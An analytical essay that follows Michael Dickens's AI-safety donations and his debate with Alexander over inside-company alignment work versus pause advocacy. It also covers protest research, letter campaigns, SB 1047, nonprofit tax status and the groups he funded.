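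Dickens's own model of research spending gives a rough idea of what such a meeting could be worth. If the decision doubled the world's total effort on alignment, the chance of success would rise by at most about 5 percentage points if the model's default limits on the cost are quartiles, or about 13 if they are the 5th and 95th percentiles. One company's choice would add less, unless that company was doing nearly all the world's alignment work. Even one percentage point would be a great deal, but only the part of the gain that friendly relations cause counts in their favor.

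In the meantime, Alexander favored what he called a "muddy middle course" of supporting activism that achieves a lot for the goodwill it uses up. He was most optimistic about preparing a pause campaign for later, when AI is improving so fast that everyone can see something extraordinary is happening. If a pause then stops companies from using their AI workers to make AI more capable, they can put those workers on alignment instead. His disagreement with Dickens is partly about timing. Alexander's plan still needs groups that are ready to campaign, and someone has to fund them in advance.

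### What Dickens conceded

Dickens replied the next day that Alexander was right about the examples, and that the comment had changed his mind "toward greater uncertainty". But he thought Alexander's picture of the decisive meeting depended on three strong assumptions: that alignment is basically easy, that AI improves gradually, and that the people running AI companies can be persuaded, most effectively by making safety seem cool. He added that he didn't expect pause protests to work either.

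Alexander accepted the assumption about speed but made it more precise. He imagined about a year in which improvements as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next arrive every few months, before any period in which they arrive every few days. He found the assumption about persuasion almost trivial, since companies already have alignment teams and presumably meet about their budgets. He was only imagining influence on a routine decision.

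OpenAI's broken promise is a problem for this answer. The company had publicly announced the share of its computing power that would go to alignment, and by Dickens's account the team still didn't get it. It is evidently easier to persuade executives to make a promise than to get them to keep it when computing power is scarce, and it will be very scarce in a race.

Alexander also rejected the idea that his view required alignment to be easy. He asked instead whether 10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for the equivalent of a century of human time would make more progress on it than one genius outside the companies looking for a new approach with roughly current AI. Even if alignment is very hard, the copies could still solve it sooner. But this assumes that people can trust the copies' work, and Dickens's main doubt about alignment bootstrapping is whether they can.

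Two days later another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, asked why so many people concerned with safety had left OpenAI if Alexander was right. Their departures are some evidence against him, since they knew the company far better than he did. They may have concluded that they had no influence there, or that they would have more elsewhere, perhaps at a rival company. Anyone who stayed because the work was going well would be much less visible than those who left.

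In an earlier comment, Alexander had warned against concluding too much from distrust of Altman. He described Altman as a cut-throat businessman, like Bill Gates or Elon Musk, and said people can make deals with him as long as they remember that he may betray them. He added that politicians and fellow activists can be just as unreliable, so a donor doesn't avoid the problem by funding policy work instead.

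### Dickens's growing distrust

The concession didn't make Dickens any more trusting. In 2024 he was already suspicious of Open Philanthropy too. He believed it would not fund groups that work against AI companies, and he noted that some of its employees stood to make money if those companies did well. As a rule of thumb, he avoided funding anything it had funded. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called this bizarre. Dickens answered that a grant from Open Philanthropy was only weak to moderate evidence against a group, and that it hardly mattered once he had looked at what the group did. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then pointed out that Open Philanthropy had just recommended a grant to one of Dickens's five favorite organisations.

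By November 2025 he had become wary of the field in general. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* he wrote that a large minority of people in AI safety were "predictably making things worse". Groups that seemed to put existential risk first had later done unrelated work, or work that increased the risk. He now wanted groups to say loudly that misaligned AI was their priority, and he avoided any that seemed to think superintelligent AI would be safe only if they controlled it.

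The word "predictably" excludes an awkward case. In a footnote, Dickens wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about extinction from AI, appears to have helped motivate Altman to start OpenAI. He thought this might be the worst thing that ever happened, but he didn't blame MIRI, because nobody could have foreseen it. The case supports Alexander's claim that public discussion of alignment inspired OpenAI's founders. But it also means that one of the worst outcomes Dickens describes came from warning about AI rather than from working inside a company, so a donor who counts unintended harm against insiders has to count it against advocates too.

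One reader, NickLaing, agreed with Dickens and wrote under *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that after five years there was no clear evidence that the "inside game" had done more good than harm. He still hoped it would prove useful at some critical stage. Alexander hopes so too, and failure in ordinary years can't entirely rule that out.

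## Does advocacy work, and which groups should get the money?

Dickens funds pause advocacy even though he agrees with critics who call a pause infeasible. "I don't think it's going to work," he wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. He doesn't expect weaker regulation or alignment research to work either. If humanity survives, which he thinks is about as likely as not, he expects the reason to be luck, such as an accident that frightens governments into acting in time. He said he had no strong argument for ranking pause advocacy first. Briefly, he argued that other plans are worse than people think and a pause is less hopeless than people think, and he relied more on the faults of the other plans.

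A donor who holds this view can still give, since a long shot is worth funding if the stakes are high enough. But the view makes the choice hard to test, because a year without progress is what Dickens predicted. When PauseAI US, the protest group he mainly supports, went a year without any big visible effect, he treated this as only weak evidence against the group.

### Could governments agree to a pause?

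Part of Dickens's case is that the public already wants AI to slow down. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he cited surveys by the AI Policy Institute, a polling group, in which 56% of voters said it would be good if AI progress slowed significantly and 27% disagreed. He had also been surprised by how much attention a 2023 open letter received, since he would have thought it unlikely to be taken seriously. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. But voters give up nothing by telling a pollster that slower progress would be good, and the companies kept training their systems after the letter.

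SB 1047, the California bill, is better evidence because legislators had to vote on it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, drafted the original version. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1. The legislature passed the bill over the objections of several large AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California adopted a milder law, SB 53, the next year, which Dickens considers far too weak to prevent extinction. Even SB 1047 would have let companies keep building more powerful models. The two bills show that a state can pass safety rules, but getting several governments to ban the development of more powerful models is much harder.

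Dickens also hoped the 2026 midterm elections would produce a friendlier Congress. He wrote that without AI safety advocates in Congress, nobody would sponsor the bills, and he considered giving to two candidates who had sponsored state AI safety legislation, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York. Three weeks before the vote, Hashim and Irwin described Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign group, as in "dire straits". Democrats then won both houses by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, but that pro-safety campaign groups had done well and strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

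The friendlier Congress has arrived, but President Trump can still veto its bills, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A pause is also a much larger request than the bills now under discussion. The election is weak evidence about the groups Dickens funds, because US law bars a 501(c)(3) from taking part in election campaigns.

Dickens was 95% confident that governments could enforce a pause without becoming authoritarian, if they wanted one. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and he argued that rules as strict as those on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that the US restricts because people make methamphetamine from it, would be enough to slow and monitor the hardware. That seems plausible within one country, but foreign governments have strategic reasons to want AI chips that they don't have for pseudoephedrine.

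OpenAI's Sam Altman has raised a different problem, known as hardware overhang. If chips keep improving while AI development is stopped, AI could leap forward once development resumes, leaving people little time to prepare. Dickens replied that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips and so slow their improvement. He also cited a report by the research group AI Impacts, which looked at overhangs in other industries and found none that behaved as people expect an AI hardware overhang to. He accused Altman of being disingenuous, since Altman also wants to fund better hardware. That may be a fair complaint about Altman, but it doesn't make the overhang any less of a problem.

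By 2025 Dickens had become more confident that a pause was the best political outcome, largely because of dangers that would remain even if someone solved alignment. People could misuse an obedient AI, gradually lose control of their institutions to AI systems, or mistreat AIs that can suffer. A November 2025 post in *Philosophical Multicore* was titled *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*. He thought a pause would give people time to deal with all these problems at once, though he held this belief weakly.

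He has since become more worried about how a pause would end, and in a September 2026 post in *Philosophical Multicore* he argued that governments would probably lift a pause too soon and everyone would die as a result. Suppose a pause prevents extinction only if it lasts long enough, and only one pause in four does. Then a campaign that makes a pause 4 percentage points more likely lowers the chance of extinction by at most 1 percentage point. If he is right, much of the value of advocacy might lie in keeping a pause in place, and a group good at organizing protests may not be good at that.

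### What protests achieve

Dickens used to be skeptical of protests. He thought people mainly took part because it was fun and made them feel useful. When he first gave to PauseAI, he had only what he later called vague arguments that protests work. In April 2025 he reviewed the five strongest studies he could find. The evidence was better than he had expected, and he became "pretty confident" that peaceful demonstrations have a positive effect.

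The difficulty in measuring that effect is that people hold big protests where many people already agree with them. If a town with a large march later votes for the marchers' side, the march may have had nothing to do with it. Some researchers solve this by using the weather. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day has little to do with local politics. Comparing similar places that happened to be dry or wet on the day gives an estimate of the effect of each additional protester:

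effect per protester = (*V*dry − *V*wet) / (*A*dry − *A*wet)

Here *V* is the average number of votes for the protesters' side at the next election and *A* is average attendance. If dry towns had 100 more protesters and later cast 500 more votes for that side, each protester added five votes.

The economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used rainfall in this way to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the US on 15 April 2009. Places with good weather had larger rallies, and later had stronger local groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Each additional protester added well over one vote, and members of Congress with large rallies in their districts later voted more conservatively. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in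 counties near nonviolent protests. Using rainfall, he estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters 1.5–7.9% toward the Republicans.

These results support the claim that a large peaceful movement can change votes, but only if the weather affects votes only through its effect on the protests. They also concern movements whose supporters had a major party to vote for. A voter persuaded by a PauseAI march may find no candidate on the ballot who supports a pause.

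Dickens found no good evidence on small protests, the kind PauseAI holds. He suspected that they help too, but was less sure. In a footnote he explained that most of their expected value comes from a small chance that they grow a lot, either through their own momentum or because a frightening event makes many more people worry about AI. The studies therefore indicate what PauseAI's protests might achieve if they became a national movement, but not how likely that is or whether a $40,000 gift makes it more likely.

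A PauseAI organizer complained in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that effective altruists stayed away from the protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. The complaint is reasonable to a point, since low turnout doesn't make a pause a bad policy. But the turnout also shows that PauseAI had trouble recruiting people who already worried about AI, who should have been the easiest to recruit.

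*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an attendee's more positive account of a PauseAI gathering that combined sign-making and lobbying training with meetings and a protest. Local organizers described handing out material at festivals and repeatedly contacting their representatives. The attendee disagreed with PauseAI's strategy less than they had expected to, and came away more supportive. This suggests that the group trains and motivates volunteers well, but Dickens's old theory about protests being fun would also predict enthusiasm among the participants.

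His new confidence doesn't cover disruptive protest. Stop AI, a separate group, has blockaded AI companies' offices. Dickens thinks the blockades are morally justified, but after reading some of the research, he called the evidence on disruptive tactics mixed. He doesn't fund the group.

### Letters to Congress

By late 2025, Dickens thought that PauseAI US might do more good through its letter-writing campaigns than through its protests. In May 2025 the group asked supporters to write to Congress against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. It later ran a campaign for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would have the federal government test advanced AI systems. Dickens estimated the cost-effectiveness of such messaging campaigns, and they looked valuable. He also believed that nobody else was running them.

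The Senate removed the ban on state AI regulation in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. PauseAI US wanted this outcome, but the margin was too large for its letters to have won the deciding votes. The letters could have influenced senators earlier, while they were still deciding, but so could the objections of governors, state attorneys general and many other groups.

Any estimate of this kind requires multiplying at least two uncertain numbers, how much a campaign raises the chance that a bill passes and how much the bill lowers the risk of extinction. As a rough comparison, Dickens's model of research spending, with its default inputs, gives $40,000 of alignment research about a 1 in 400,000 chance of being decisive. Suppose the same sum spent on letters makes a bill 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass. If the bill cuts the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, the letters lower the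 risk by 1 in 100,000, four times as much as the research. If the bill cuts it by only 0.1 points, the letters lower the risk by 1 in a million, which is less than the research.

The case for letters therefore depends on how much good a weak bill does. Dickens's best guess is that such bills won't prevent extinction by themselves. He supports them partly because he could be wrong and partly because they can prepare for stronger rules. For example, protecting whistleblowers could expose dangerous behavior, and monitoring computing power would make it easier to shut systems down later. If few of these bills ever lead to stronger ones, the letters are worth much less.

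### Where the money went

For the 2024 post, Dickens spent one to two hours on each of 28 groups. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 each to its international counterpart PauseAI Global and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests what messages about AI risk persuade people. His other top candidates were the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and MIRI.

| Group | Main work | 2024 plan | 2025 plan |
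|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Protests, letter-writing, some lobbying | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| PauseAI Global | Protests and local groups | $5,000 | No gift announced |
| AI Safety and Governance Fund | Message testing | $5,000 | No further gift |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying and model legislation | Top candidate | Not reviewed again |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to policymakers | Top candidate | Still a favorite |
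| MIRI | Arguing for a halt and studying how to enforce one | Top candidate | Still a favorite |

Dickens liked the AI Safety and Governance Fund because its experiments could produce useful data for little money. By November 2025 he had given it $10,000. He then held off on giving more because it had started a new project, a chatbot that discusses extinction risk, and he wasn't sure how valuable more message testing would be.

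The Center for AI Policy had written the kind of bill Dickens wanted. It would have required buyers of $30,000 AI chips to register and developers of the most advanced systems to get permits, and it would have let the government shut down a system that was going rogue. Dickens wrote on Manifund, a fundraising site, that his budget was too small to support the group, and he encouraged foundations to do so. His Manifund record also lists some much smaller gifts, including $451 for stipends for PauseAI volunteers.

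In 2025 Dickens chose PauseAI US because it organized protests and letter campaigns, had little money and got no support from grantmakers. It had also hired a full-time lobbyist, who was less experienced than some lobbyists but talked plainly about extinction. He chose it even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the grantmaker he trusts most, was matching gifts to MIRI up to $1.3 million and to Palisade up to $900,000. If the match was dollar for dollar, he must have thought a dollar did more than twice as much good at PauseAI US as at MIRI or Palisade, unless he expected other donors to use up the matching money anyway.

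### Objections to the choices

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, objected to the largest of the 2024 gifts, calling its recipient, PauseAI US, net-negative and deceptive because of a protest about OpenAI and the Pentagon. OpenAI had dropped an explicit ban on military use from its rules in January 2024 and was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, so the protest was about something real. The charge of deception concerns how the organizers presented it. Samin competes with PauseAI US for donors, but he was also criticizing the judgement of one of his own funders.

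Deception would be a serious fault by Dickens's own standards. He argues that advocates should say what they believe, because honesty helps people who are right more than people who are wrong, while power helps both equally. A year later he increased his gift to PauseAI US and praised its lobbying for being straightforward. His praise is a reason to trust the group's lobbying, but it doesn't answer Samin's complaint about the protest.

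Other commenters objected that Dickens judged groups by public documents, which leave out much of what policy organisations do. A group that changes a senator's mind in private, for example, often can't publish the fact. Dickens had addressed a version of this argument in the post itself, asking why anyone should expect a group's private work to be better if its public reports are poor. He also distrusts political groups' accounts of their own success, which are often the only accounts available.

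His caution favors groups that work in public, whether or not they achieve more. In the abstract, he prefers political advocacy to protests, but he supports a protest group partly because he finds protests easier to evaluate. His method can also produce harsh verdicts from very little evidence. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in government offices and think tanks. Dickens looked at six of its fellows' highlighted accomplishments, judged two likely harmful and three perhaps slightly useful, and was 55% confident that the world would be better off without the institute. This verdict doesn't hurt a donor who won't be supporting Horizon anyway, but other readers might take it as a considered finding.

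Commenters also thought Dickens should have let the groups check his draft, and cited a correction about MIRI. He had said in the post that he didn't do this, mainly because it would take a lot of extra work. In 2025 he spent about 200 hours on the decision and again had to correct a description after publishing, this time of the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which he had funded himself. Sending each group its own entry would have added little to those 200 hours.

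Dickens's rule of thumb against groups that Open Philanthropy had funded also fits badly with his own reviews. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $9 million, yet Dickens credits the center with drafting SB 1047, and the bill's wide support helped persuade him that policy could work.

### Does a group's tax status matter?

In April 2026 a writer on the EA Forum urged donors to stop funding AI safety research and give instead to 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby freely. According to the post, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. The writer accepted that donors would lose their tax deduction and proposed that they give an amount that would cost them the same after tax as a deductible gift. Someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) can deduct all but the first $25,000.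 At a 35% tax rate, the deduction saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. For this donor, a 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as a 501(c)(3) to be the better choice. For someone whose yearly gifts are too small to earn a deduction, it only has to do slightly more good.

Dickens broadly agreed, but replied that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than the difference between 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s. PauseAI US, Palisade and MIRI are all 501(c)(3)s that do advocacy, and he thought all of them except perhaps MIRI were short of money. Lobbying is only one kind of advocacy, and he wasn't sure how it compares with the rest. The writer answered that tax status is still a useful guide for donors, because private foundations and most donor-advised funds can give to a 501(c)(3) but mostly can't fund a 501(c)(4). Dickens accepted this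 disadvantage, but didn't think it explained much of the shortage, since big funders mostly avoid advocacy under either status.

Dickens's favorite lobbying group is ControlAI, a 501(c)(4) that his donor-advised fund can't support. It began in Britain and wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI for at least 20 years. He likes it because it writes openly about what it does. When he asked about donating, he learned that it accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more, two and a half times what he had planned to give PauseAI US.
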